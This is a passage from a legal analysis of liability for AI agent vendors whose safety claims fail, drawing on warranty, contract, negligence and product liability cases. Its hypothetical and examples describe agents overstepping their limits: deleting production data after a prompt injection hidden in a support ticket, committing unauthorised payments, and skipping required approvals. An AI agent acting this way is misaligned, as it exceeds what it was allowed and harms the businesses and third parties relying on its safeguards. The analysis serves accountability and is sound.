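| Express warranty | None | Financial or physical | Depends on the state; not in California |
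| Fraud | Knowledge or recklessness | Financial or physical | No |
| Negligent misrepresentation, § 311 | Carelessness | Physical | No |
| Negligent misrepresentation, § 552 | Carelessness | Financial | No, but the claimant must be in the intended audience |
| Public misrepresentation, § 402B | None | Physical | No |

### "Shatter-proof" glass and a "completely safe" golf ball

In May 1930 a man named Baxter bought a Model A Ford from a dealer. Ford's catalogue advertised a shatter-proof windshield, "so made that it will not fly or shatter under the hardest impact". That October a pebble from a passing car hit the windshield, and Baxter lost his left eye to the flying glass. The trial judge refused to admit Ford's catalogues as evidence and ended the case before the jury could decide it.

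Ford argued that it could not have given Baxter a warranty because it had no contract with him. The Washington Supreme Court rejected this in *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932). The judges reasoned that manufacturers now created demand through radio, billboards and print, and that it would be unjust to let them do so with false claims and then deny injured buyers a remedy. They also stressed that an ordinary person could not tell shatter-proof glass from regular glass by looking at it.

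Baxter won the retrial, according to the later *Murphy v. Plymouth Motor Corporation*. Ford appealed again and lost in 1934, when the court considered it irrelevant whether anyone made a better windshield. On that reasoning, if a vendor claimed its agent "cannot" do something, proving that competitors' guardrails were no better would not help its defense.

The dealer was not liable because its purchase order stated that the dealer gave no warranty and that the order was the entire contract. Baxter therefore could not use the catalogues against the dealer.

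The product in Hauter was the Golfing Gizmo, a golf ball on a cord that let beginners practise at home. Its label read "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player". Fred Hauter, a teenager, apparently hit underneath the ball and caught the cord with his club. The ball looped round, struck his temple and caused brain damage. The jury found for the sellers, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. The Supreme Court of California agreed that Hauter was entitled to win on every claim, including express warranty and section 402B.

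The sellers said the Gizmo was completely safe only for a player who hit the ball squarely. The court answered that they had designed it for beginners, who rarely do, and that their own instructions anticipated bad shots. The sellers' reading of the promise would have protected very few buyers. The court looked to what a consumer reasonably believed, not what the sellers privately intended. It treated "completely safe" as a statement of fact, but thought another line in the catalogue, that buyers would soon be "challenging Jack Nicklaus", was probably puffery.

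### Applying the two cases to an agent

The hypothetical vendor could borrow the Gizmo sellers' argument and say that its promise that the agent "cannot delete production data without human approval" covers only normal instructions, not a malicious support ticket. This argument should fail for the same reason theirs did. The vendor sold an agent that reads tickets from strangers, some of whom will send malicious ones, just as some beginners will mishit the ball.

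The point about hidden defects applies less fully to AI agents. A customer cannot easily tell whether a trained safeguard would resist an attack, just as Baxter could not test his windshield without risking breaking it. But a business can often check whether the login it gave the agent allows deletions. The vendor would argue that a customer who never checked did not reasonably rely on the promise.

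Neither case helps much with the 99.9% claim, because the customer would have to prove it false and one deletion does not do that.

The largest difference is the type of harm. Baxter and Hauter suffered serious injuries, while the hypothetical customer lost data and money. A court would probably not treat deleted records as physical harm under section 402B, and it might not treat a cloud service as goods. The section is a much better fit for agents that control machines. If a vendor sold a warehouse robot as unable to move when a person is within reach, and the robot crushed a worker's hand, the worker's case would closely resemble Hauter's.

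### How agent contracts limit the promise

Vendors sell most agents on standard software terms with little or no change, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026). Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers consistently made users responsible for whether the tools' output was correct, safe and legal. They also treated an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, however independently the agent acted.

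The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for what their agents do and buy, and requires them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task". A clause like this conflicts with marketing that presents approval as built in. It could also weaken a fraud claim, since the vendor can argue that a customer who agreed to supervise the agent could not reasonably have relied on the agent's own safeguards.

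An "as is" clause is the most familiar way to disclaim warranties. Anthropic, for example, supplies its business products "as is" and "as available", "without warranty of any kind" except where its *Commercial Terms of Service* expressly provide one. Such clauses work well against implied warranties, which the law adds to a sale automatically (for example, that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose), but badly against express warranties. In Hauter, the court held that an express promise overrides a disclaimer that contradicts it, unless the parties clearly agreed otherwise.

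However, this rule protects only promises that are part of the contract. Most vendors add an integration clause, which makes the written contract the parties' entire agreement and usually excludes earlier statements, including advertisements. The dealer in Baxter won because of such a clause. The Gizmo's sellers had no such clause and relied mainly on a drawing of a golfer using the product correctly. The hypothetical customer therefore has a warranty claim only if the approval promise appears in the contract or in a document the contract adopts.

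Vendors differ on whether they promise that a product will match its documentation. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation", which includes documentation it makes publicly available. If the hypothetical vendor used this wording and put its approval claim in its public documentation, the claim would be a warranty. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no similar promise. A business choosing between agents should look for this clause because it determines whether statements in the documentation are enforceable.

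The cap then limits how much a successful claim can recover. The law firm Honigman reports that most AI vendor agreements cap total liability at 12 months of fees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI do so. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) found a cap of one times fees in 96% of cloud software contracts signed on Common Paper's standard form in the year to June 2026. That sample covers all kinds of software and excludes vendors that insist on their own terms.

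Customers are winning some exceptions to liability caps. The share of these contracts with at least one uncapped type of claim rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year. These exceptions tend to cover gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud. Only 3.8% of the contracts set a higher cap for privacy and security breaches. One contract in five now has a negotiated change to its AI terms, up from under 4% in 2024, and some vendors use these changes to make customers solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

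Many contracts also exclude categories of loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists lost profits, lost data and indirect losses among the usual exclusions, and gives the example of a coding agent deleting a database to illustrate losses that customers cannot recover. Under such terms, the hypothetical customer might not receive even $60,000. The customer could argue that losing the database was a direct loss, which some exclusions do not cover, but the cap would still apply.

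The firm thinks customers who pay large sums can often negotiate higher caps and better warranties, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may have to limit what the agent can do. The hypothetical customer, who pays $60,000 a year, is probably in the weaker position.

Baxter suggests that a customer could also sue a developer that advertises its model's safety to the public but reaches customers only through other vendors. Much like Ford, that developer has no contract with the customer to limit its liability. But Anthropic extends its cap to its "licensors", whereas OpenAI's cap mentions only the two parties to the agreement. If the hypothetical vendor used Anthropic's wording, the developer that licensed the model to it could invoke the $60,000 limit.

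Anthropic and OpenAI also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, and both bar class actions. If the false approval claim harmed all 1,000 of the hypothetical vendor's customers, each would have to bring its own case, though OpenAI's agreement groups similar claims into batches of up to 50 when the same lawyers bring at least 25 of them. Arbitrators' decisions do not bind courts, so arbitration may keep the law on agent warranties undeveloped. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first major disputes over agents to be between vendors and business customers, and the public may hear little about them.

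### The economic loss rule

A customer with a weak contract claim may try negligence or product liability instead. The economic loss rule usually blocks these claims when the loss is purely financial. Businesses can divide financial risks by contract, and a customer that accepted a liability cap should not be able to avoid it by suing in tort.

The rule does not block claims for personal injury or for damage to property other than the product itself. The hypothetical customer could reasonably argue that its database was separate property, which the agent destroyed, but courts have not settled whether data counts as property for this purpose. Even if the customer won this argument, it might not recover more, because a liability cap can also cover negligence and product liability, as Anthropic's does.

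Fraud claims have a better chance. In Robinson Helicopter v. Dana (2004), a parts maker falsely certified that its helicopter clutches met the required specification. California's highest court allowed the fraud claim even though the helicopter company's losses were financial. A vendor that knowingly gave customers a false security certificate would be open to a similar claim. Claims under section 552 are less certain. The section is meant to compensate financial loss, but many courts will not let a customer use it against a company it already has a contract with.

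### When fraud or gross negligence lifts the cap

California law, which Anthropic and OpenAI choose for most customers outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products (2025), the state's highest court held that this ban covers caps on damages for wilful injury as well as complete exemptions. Companies can still cap damages for a simple breach of contract, even a deliberate one. To avoid such a cap, the hypothetical customer would need to show that the vendor lied to win the sale, not just that the agent failed to work as the contract promised.

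Delaware law is more favourable to vendors, and it is the most common choice in Common Paper's contracts. If a business customer clearly states in the contract that it did not rely on statements made outside it, Delaware courts will usually hold the customer to that, even when it alleges fraud. They will not protect a seller that deliberately lied in the contract itself. A customer that cares about an approval step is therefore better protected if the vendor promises it in the contract.

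OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the liability cap for wilful misconduct and gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from reasonable care. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, a record of OpenAI's business terms, indicates that these exceptions remained in 2026. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but their limits apply only as far as the law permits.

If the contract does not address the question, the answer depends on the state. In Sommer v. Federal Signal (1992), New York's highest court refused to let a fire alarm company use its contract to avoid liability for gross negligence after a dispatcher had allegedly ignored alarm signals. The same rule makes caps unenforceable if they limit damages to a nominal sum. Lawyers could argue either way about whether $60,000 is nominal compared with a $2 million loss.

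A vendor that carefully tested its approval step would not be grossly negligent just because the step failed once. The customer would have a much stronger case if engineers had reported that the agent was skipping approvals and the vendor had kept selling it without a fix or a warning. Delta Air Lines has alleged gross negligence in its suit against CrowdStrike over a faulty software update.

| What the hypothetical customer proves | Likely maximum recovery |
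|---|---|
| The approval claim was an honest mistake and outside the contract | Nothing for breach of warranty; $60,000 if negligent misrepresentation succeeds |
| The approval claim was an honest mistake and a term of the contract | $60,000, or less if the contract excludes lost data |
| The vendor was grossly negligent | $60,000 or $2 million, depending on the contract and the state |
| The vendor committed fraud | $2 million, and possibly punitive damages |

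Customers with large losses therefore have a strong reason to allege fraud. Ignoring legal costs, a 3% chance of recovering $2 million is worth as much on average as a certain $60,000. The vendor's internal messages would become the most important evidence, because they show what the vendor knew when it described the product's safety features. An arbitrator would usually hear the fraud claim, since fraud in selling a product does not normally cancel the arbitration clause.

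### Auditors and others who vouch for an agent

A customer may also have relied on someone other than the vendor. In 1966, a woman bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping magazine seal, and the same day she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. The magazine told readers, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". She alleged that its publisher, Hearst, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

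In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let a buyer sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation after she was injured wearing shoes that carried its Good Housekeeping seal. Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, so it owed buyers ordinary care in issuing the seal. It could not defend its claim that the products were "good ones" as opinion, because it had presented itself as an independent party with special knowledge. The seal's promise of a replacement or refund did not limit what she could recover for her injury.

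The judges rejected her warranty and strict liability claims because Hearst had at most implied that it examined samples, so it should not be liable for a fault in one particular pair. They let the rest of her case go ahead without deciding whether Hearst had been careless.

Later courts have kept this liability narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a magazine was not liable for a product it had only advertised. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), a case about certified chicken, the court described *Hanberry* as a decision about a physically injured buyer, according to an excerpt published by Alexi, a legal research service.

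That limit matters for agents, which mostly cause financial losses. California's highest court held in Bily v. Arthur Young (1992) that investors could sue a company's auditor over a negligently false report only if the auditor had meant to influence them or a limited group that included them. A certificate issued for display to buyers meets this test more easily than a confidential report to the vendor, but a court might find that all possible buyers are too large a group.

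Suppose an auditor certified the hypothetical vendor's approval step without testing it, to reassure the vendor's 1,000 customers. If the customer could sue the auditor, the $60,000 cap would probably not apply, because the auditor is not a party to the contract and caps like Anthropic's extend only to affiliates and licensors. The auditor could face a claim for the full $2 million. Auditors therefore have good reason to certify only that a vendor followed certain procedures, which would make their certificates less useful to buyers. An evaluator that publishes its own test results and is not paid to help sell the product faces less risk of liability under Hanberry.

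The FTC can also act against certifiers, even if no customer was injured. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

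The order also barred TRUSTe from giving other companies the means to mislead people. TRUSTe had supplied clients with wording that described it as a non-profit, and did not make them update the wording after it became a for-profit company in 2008. That is a stronger basis for liability than the one the FTC abandoned in Rytr, because TRUSTe wrote the inaccurate words itself. An agent auditor takes a similar risk if it gives vendors a badge reading "independently proven safe" after checking only their written policies.

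Even an annual check may be too infrequent for an agent, since a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight. An auditor would be safer if its certificate listed the version tested, the date and the tests run, and if the vendor had to stop using the certificate after a major change until the auditor retested the product.

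## Negligence when a guardrail fails

A stranger harmed by an agent has no contract with the vendor and usually has to sue in negligence. A customer can bring the same claim, though the liability cap in its contract may still limit what it recovers. Either claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached that duty by taking too little care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. An overstated safety claim can make several of these elements easier to prove.

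### Who owes a duty to whom

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. Suppose the customer in the hypothetical case services elevators, and the deleted database held its inspection schedule. An elevator misses an inspection and fails, and a tenant breaks a leg. The customer owed the tenant a duty of care because it had taken on the maintenance. The vendor probably did too, if it could foresee that businesses would use its agent to manage safety records.

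The tenant cannot sue the agent itself. An AI system has no legal personality and so owes no duties, which means a claimant has to trace the harm to a person or a company (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026).

| Claim | Is there a duty? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Injured stranger against the customer | Yes, if the injury was foreseeable | Showing that the customer used the agent carelessly |
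| Injured stranger against the vendor | Probably, if the injury was foreseeable | The customer's own carelessness may have contributed |
| Customer against the vendor | Yes for physical harm, doubtful for financial loss | The economic loss rule and the contract's cap |
| Stranger with only financial losses, against either | Usually not | The economic loss rule |

Unlike the customer, the tenant never agreed to the vendor's terms, so the $60,000 cap does not apply to the tenant's claim for the broken leg.

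### The Hand formula

Courts often explain breach with a formula from a case about a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after workers from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

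In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Suppose each of the hypothetical vendor's 1,000 customers has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $2 million because the agent deletes its data. The expected loss is $2,000 per customer, or $2 million a year in total. An approval gate outside the model, which blocks every deletion until a person confirms it, would cost the vendor $400,000 a year and remove 90% of the risk. The gate would therefore avoid $1.8 million of expected loss a year, 4.5 times its cost, and a vendor that leaves it out is negligent under the formula.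 The calculation uses the customer's full $2 million loss, not the $60,000 that the vendor would owe under its cap.

This result does not depend on precise estimates. The gate would still be worth its cost if the yearly chance of a deletion were only 0.025%, a quarter of the assumed figure. The vendor's best reply would be that approvals also take up customers' time, which is part of the burden. But that time would have to cost each customer more than $1,400 a year, or 28 hours at $50 an hour, to outweigh the gate's benefit. A more serious problem is that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. If the gate removed less than 20% of the risk, it would prevent less in expected losses than the $400,000 it costs.

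The formula also limits what a vendor has to do. With the gate in place, the remaining expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the vendor would not have to buy a second safeguard for $250,000, even one that worked perfectly. One customer would still lose its data every ten years on average, and would have no negligence claim. A vendor can therefore take reasonable care and still be liable for deception if it advertises that such a deletion "cannot" happen.

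Hand applied the formula without numbers, relying on the short winter days and on how often wartime crews moved barges around the harbor. Courts will often have to judge agents in the same rough way, because vendors rarely know how likely a serious failure is. The formula is still useful for a low-burden precaution such as an approval gate, because a wide range of plausible estimates leads to the same result.

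The careless barge owner in *Carroll Towing* was also a claimant, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because its attendant was away. A court could apply the same reasoning to the hypothetical customer. If an engineer could have restricted the agent's login for $500 and so avoided almost all of the customer's $2,000 expected loss, the customer was careless too. In most states its share of the fault would reduce its damages. If a jury put that share at 30%, the customer could recover at most $1.4 million, before any cap.

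### Industry custom and unreliable safeguards

A vendor may argue that its guardrails were as good as its competitors'. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) rejected a similar argument from a tug company. In March 1928, two of its tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one tug line supplied its crews with radios at the time.

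Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he thought a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and they gave tugs a warning not available any other way. Since some tugs already carried radios, he concluded that the owners of the others were too slack.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both require a person's approval before certain operations (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). A vendor whose agent can delete live data would therefore have trouble arguing that an approval gate was impractical, even if most of its competitors left it out.

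Training and filters are harder to judge, because a successful attack does not by itself show that the vendor was careless. But a vendor can still be negligent for leaving out an imperfect safeguard. In the hypothetical case, a filter that costs $100,000 a year and stops only 30% of harmful deletions would avoid $600,000 of expected loss, so under the formula the vendor must use it unless a better safeguard has already removed most of the risk.

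Hand's remarks about pumps in his opinion on the tugs may be more useful here than his remarks about radios. The barges had leaked, and Hand did not think a leak in a gale proved a barge unfit, since a storm can open weak seams that no inspection would find. He thought a barge needs working pumps for this very reason, and the pumps on both barges had failed. Similarly, a vendor that knows its filter will sometimes miss an attack needs other safeguards to contain the damage, such as a permission limit, an approval gate or a 30-day backup. A court can assess these safeguards without deciding how good a model's training should have been.

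Reasonable care may sometimes mean not giving an agent a dangerous ability at all. If the ability to delete live data is worth $500 a year to each customer, removing it costs $500,000 and avoids the full $2 million of expected loss. If the ability is worth $5,000, removing it costs more than it saves, and the vendor should keep it and add the gate.

### How an overstated claim changes the case

The hypothetical vendor's approval claim would weaken its argument that the customer should have restricted the agent's login, because the claim made that precaution seem unnecessary. A business that believes the agent "cannot delete production data without human approval" will reasonably think a deletion is much less likely than it is. If it estimates the yearly chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, its expected loss appears to be $200, and spending $500 on a safer login no longer looks worthwhile.

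A safety claim can also create a duty to third parties. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that undertakes a service for a client can owe this duty if it should recognise that the service is necessary for third parties' protection. If it performs the service carelessly and a third party suffers physical harm as a result, it is liable if its carelessness increased the risk, if it had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third party, or if someone relied on it to do the job.

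In the elevator example, suppose the customer used to have a manager check every change to the inspection schedule, but stopped because the vendor promised an approval step. The tenant was then harmed because the customer relied on that promise. The tenant's case would be fairly strong if the vendor marketed its agent to elevator companies, and weaker if it sold a general office tool and had no reason to think about elevators.

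The vendor would probably respond that it described a product and did not undertake a service. This defence is stronger for software that runs entirely on the customer's computers than for a hosted agent whose vendor screens each action as it happens. Section 324A covers only physical harm, so it would not help a business that lost only money.

The vendor's own test results may matter most. If they showed that the agent skipped the approval step in 2% of risky actions, the vendor could hardly argue that the deletion was unforeseeable. If the vendor kept advertising the approval step after seeing these results, that would also be evidence of gross negligence, which can lift a liability cap in some states. Avoiding tests would not protect the vendor, because the standard is what a reasonable vendor would have known, and failing to test can itself be a breach of the duty of care.

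### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike is the most prominent current case about a failure to test software. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update to its Falcon security software. The update caused a worldwide computer outage, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. According to Gizmodo, the airline puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel.

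In May 2025, Georgia state judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error in its update if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe also noted, in a passage quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

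The ruling shows only that Delta's allegations, if true, could amount to gross negligence. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains that Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no claim could succeed. The article still treats the ruling as a defeat for Delta, because Judge Ellerbe rejected what it considers the airline's most serious allegations and the contract may cap the damages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike puts its maximum liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. This would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

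Delta's own conduct is also in dispute. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the airline's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. According to Fortune (2024), CrowdStrike said its chief executive had personally offered help and got no reply, while Delta's chief executive said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice. If a jury agrees with CrowdStrike, Delta may have to bear the losses that a faster recovery would have avoided.

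Delta itself faces claims from passengers whose travel was disrupted, and in January 2026 a federal judge let them revive some of those claims, as Caulder (2026) reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. A business that uses an agent could similarly be liable to its own customers for a vendor's mistake, while the vendor's contract limits how much the business can recover from the vendor. Delta's case against CrowdStrike does not appear to have reached trial or settled.

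An agent vendor that changes its underlying model and releases the update to every customer without testing the guardrails could face the same allegation as CrowdStrike. It could reduce the risk by testing the update and releasing it to a few customers first. But Delta's argument depends on an error that one test would have revealed. A trained safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts would almost always pass a single test, so a customer would have to show that a reasonable vendor would have tested much more.

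### Proving that the breach caused the loss

A claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. The hypothetical customer can show this for the missing approval gate, which would have prevented 90% of such deletions. It would be harder to show if the vendor's only breach was leaving out a filter that stops 30% of them, because there is a 70% chance that the deletion would have happened anyway.

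The customer might solve this problem by having an expert run the malicious support ticket through the missing filter many times to measure how often the filter blocks it. If the filter blocks this ticket 95% of the time, the 30% average no longer matters much. The test would require the original ticket and a record of the agent's settings, so the customer should preserve both after an incident.

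The vendor would probably also blame the attacker who wrote the ticket. Courts sometimes hold that a third party's later act breaks the chain of causation. They usually don't if the defendant should have foreseen the act, especially if the missing precaution was meant to guard against such acts. Hand thought the barge's owner should have expected harbor crews to be careless in the wartime rush. He distinguished an earlier case in which boys had maliciously cast a boat loose and its owner was not liable.

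An attack that hides an instruction in a support ticket is as foreseeable as the hacking in the Wyndham case, so comparing it to the boys' prank would be a weak defence for the vendor. The vendor would have a better defence if the attacker had used a new method that no competent tester would have tried, although an approval gate might still have stopped the deletion.

Vendors can also foresee that many businesses will give an agent more access than it needs and that some employees will approve actions without reading them. Such carelessness usually splits the fault between customer and vendor rather than ending the vendor's liability. A customer that switches off the approval gate after a clear warning is in a much weaker position. Yao argues that such an informed and specific choice should increase the customer's share of the fault, but should not excuse the vendor if the agent then does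 something drastic that the customer never had in mind.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, now California Civil Code section 1714.46, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. In the elevator example, it applies to the model's developer, the vendor and the elevator company.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had escaped liability by arguing that its AI was responsible instead. It cited one attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

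The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would use it to exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

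Because of these exceptions, AB 316 has a fairly small effect. It bars the hypothetical vendor from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent decided to delete the database. The vendor can still argue that no reasonable vendor could have foreseen that the agent would do this, and rely on much of the same evidence. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It is probably most useful for stopping a vendor from telling a jury that the agent itself was to blame.

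### Proposals for agents

Some scholars think ordinary negligence law needs more specific rules for agents. Yao proposes that courts use an agent's logs to find the step at which it departed from what its user had authorised. He discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), a payment the man had not authorised.

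Yao compares this user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Yao therefore thinks responsibility should move to the company that let the agent make large financial commitments without asking. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would hold its developer strictly liable for a design defect.

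Comparing the agent to a contractor explains why the user might escape liability, but not why the vendor should take it on. A victim can sue a careless human contractor but not an agent. Yao argues that the vendor should be liable because it resembles a company that gives a contractor dangerous tools without any constraints. This is a good reason, but it is close to an ordinary negligence argument that the vendor should have built in a safeguard.

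Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements. An agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show users its sources and how uncertain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing their goal, and keep logs that reveal any tampering. One advantage of the standard is that a judge could look for these features without assessing a model's outputs. But a vendor could meet the first requirement with a gate that interrupts people so often that they approve everything. The Hand formula avoids this problem because it depends on how much risk a gate removes. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts and that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions or users' behavior.

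The proposal on logs is more convincing. The vendor usually controls the records that would show whether its agent asked for approval. Yao suggests that if those records are missing or incomplete, courts should be able to infer that they would have hurt the vendor's case, or require the vendor to disprove the claim. Otherwise, a vendor could make itself harder to sue by not keeping logs that could be used against it.

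Other scholars disagree about how much fault a claimant should have to prove. David Vladeck has argued that strict liability may be the only stable approach for highly autonomous systems. Anat Lior would keep negligence and ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the specific one. Yao objects that this test helps establish a duty but does not show how to divide fault among several parties. The objection is fair, but foreseeability isn't needed for that purpose, because juries already divide fault by comparing how careless each party was.

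Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine an agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent. The first proxy is useful because a missing permission limit is good evidence of how the vendor designed its product. But good architecture doesn't prove that the vendor took care, since its managers may have ignored reports that a safeguard was failing. The proxy for intent adds little in a negligence case because negligence does not require intent.

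### How jurors might divide the fault

If a stranger's case reaches a jury, the jurors may have to divide the fault between the vendor, the business that used the agent and the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 199 US participants recruited online would do this. Each participant judged two of four invented cases involving $100,000 losses. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up a website, and it deleted a neighbor's business records from their shared server without asking.

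The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Finally, the participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and gave a third answer.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once, in 97 answers altogether. When they could no longer blame the system, they shifted at least part of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of those 97 answers (73%).

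One set of answers shows what such a shift can cost. Three participants each gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. They then reassigned the system's 15% in different ways:

| Participant | Victim | Company | User | What happened to the AI system's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | All three took some, in proportion to their earlier shares |
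| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and the user took more than all of it |

If each defendant pays only for its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under the first division and $30,000 under the third. The second participant's answer counts towards the 73%, although it kept the parties' relative shares the same. Only 26 of 95 answers (27%) shifted more blame to the victim or the user than keeping those relative shares would. The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that people excuse the company when they can no longer blame the AI.

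The deleted-records case should worry customers because participants gave the victim an average of 41% of the fault after the researchers removed the AI system as an option. In one group of 51 answers, a third put the victim's share between 50% and 70%. Under those answers, the victim would have recovered nothing in states that deny compensation to anyone at least half at fault. However, the researchers had designed the case to put some fault on the victim, who managed the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending a free backup.

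Learning about such cut-offs rarely changed the participants' answers. Among participants who learned of a cut-off, 10 of 258 answers moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not learn of one. Nguyen and colleagues use this result to support joint and several liability for companies and users that are careless with generative AI. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, which helps if the user has no money. The rule would not help when jurors shift the blame to the victim. It could also make a vendor that was 10% at fault pay almost the entire loss, which the researchers accept may be hard on small companies.

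One participant's answers suggest how much false safety claims could matter, though the study did not test such claims. In a case about a leaked manuscript, this person first gave the company 10% of the fault, then raised it to 51% after assuming that the company had told the user the data would be safe. 51% was the threshold at which the company could have to pay the whole award, so the participant may have wanted to help the victim and looked for a reason to raise the figure. A much better test would give some participants a false safety claim and others none.

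Real juries may also behave differently from the participants, who all had university degrees, decided alone, and heard no lawyers or witnesses. Juries will probably matter more to injured third parties than to business customers, whose contracts often require arbitration.

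## Product liability and the lessons of Tesla's Autopilot

A product liability claimant has to show that the product was defective, rather than that the vendor was careless, as in negligence. For some defects, the maker's care is irrelevant. People who never bought the product can also sue if it injures them. The closest precedent for an autonomous product whose safety was allegedly oversold is Benavides v. Tesla, in which a Florida jury awarded about $243 million over a fatal crash by a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

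### Three kinds of defect and two tests

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. It has a design defect if the intended design is itself unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker failed to warn adequately about a foreseeable danger. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent's design was defective because it lacked guardrails, needed no human approval for high-stakes actions, or had not been tested for foreseeable misuse. The firm also expects warning claims over undisclosed limitations and security risks.

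Manufacturing defects are the easiest basis for a claim, but software rarely fits the category because every copy is normally the same. The claimants in Benavides asked the judge to leave open whether mistakes in developing AI software could count as manufacturing defects. She refused, because a manufacturing defect affects a particular item rather than a whole product line. On that reasoning, the Cursor bug that let agents ignore a file-deletion setting would be a design defect, even though nobody at the company intended it.

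Courts use two tests for design defects, and some states, including Florida and California, accept either. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product, used in a reasonably foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

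Marketing matters most under the consumer-expectations test. A customer who reads that an agent "cannot delete production data without human approval" expects this never to happen, so even one unapproved deletion falls short of that expectation. A vendor that publishes how often testers got past its guardrail creates a lower expectation. The risk-utility test weighs much the same costs and benefits as the Hand formula, so modest advertising would not protect a vendor that left out a cheap approval gate.

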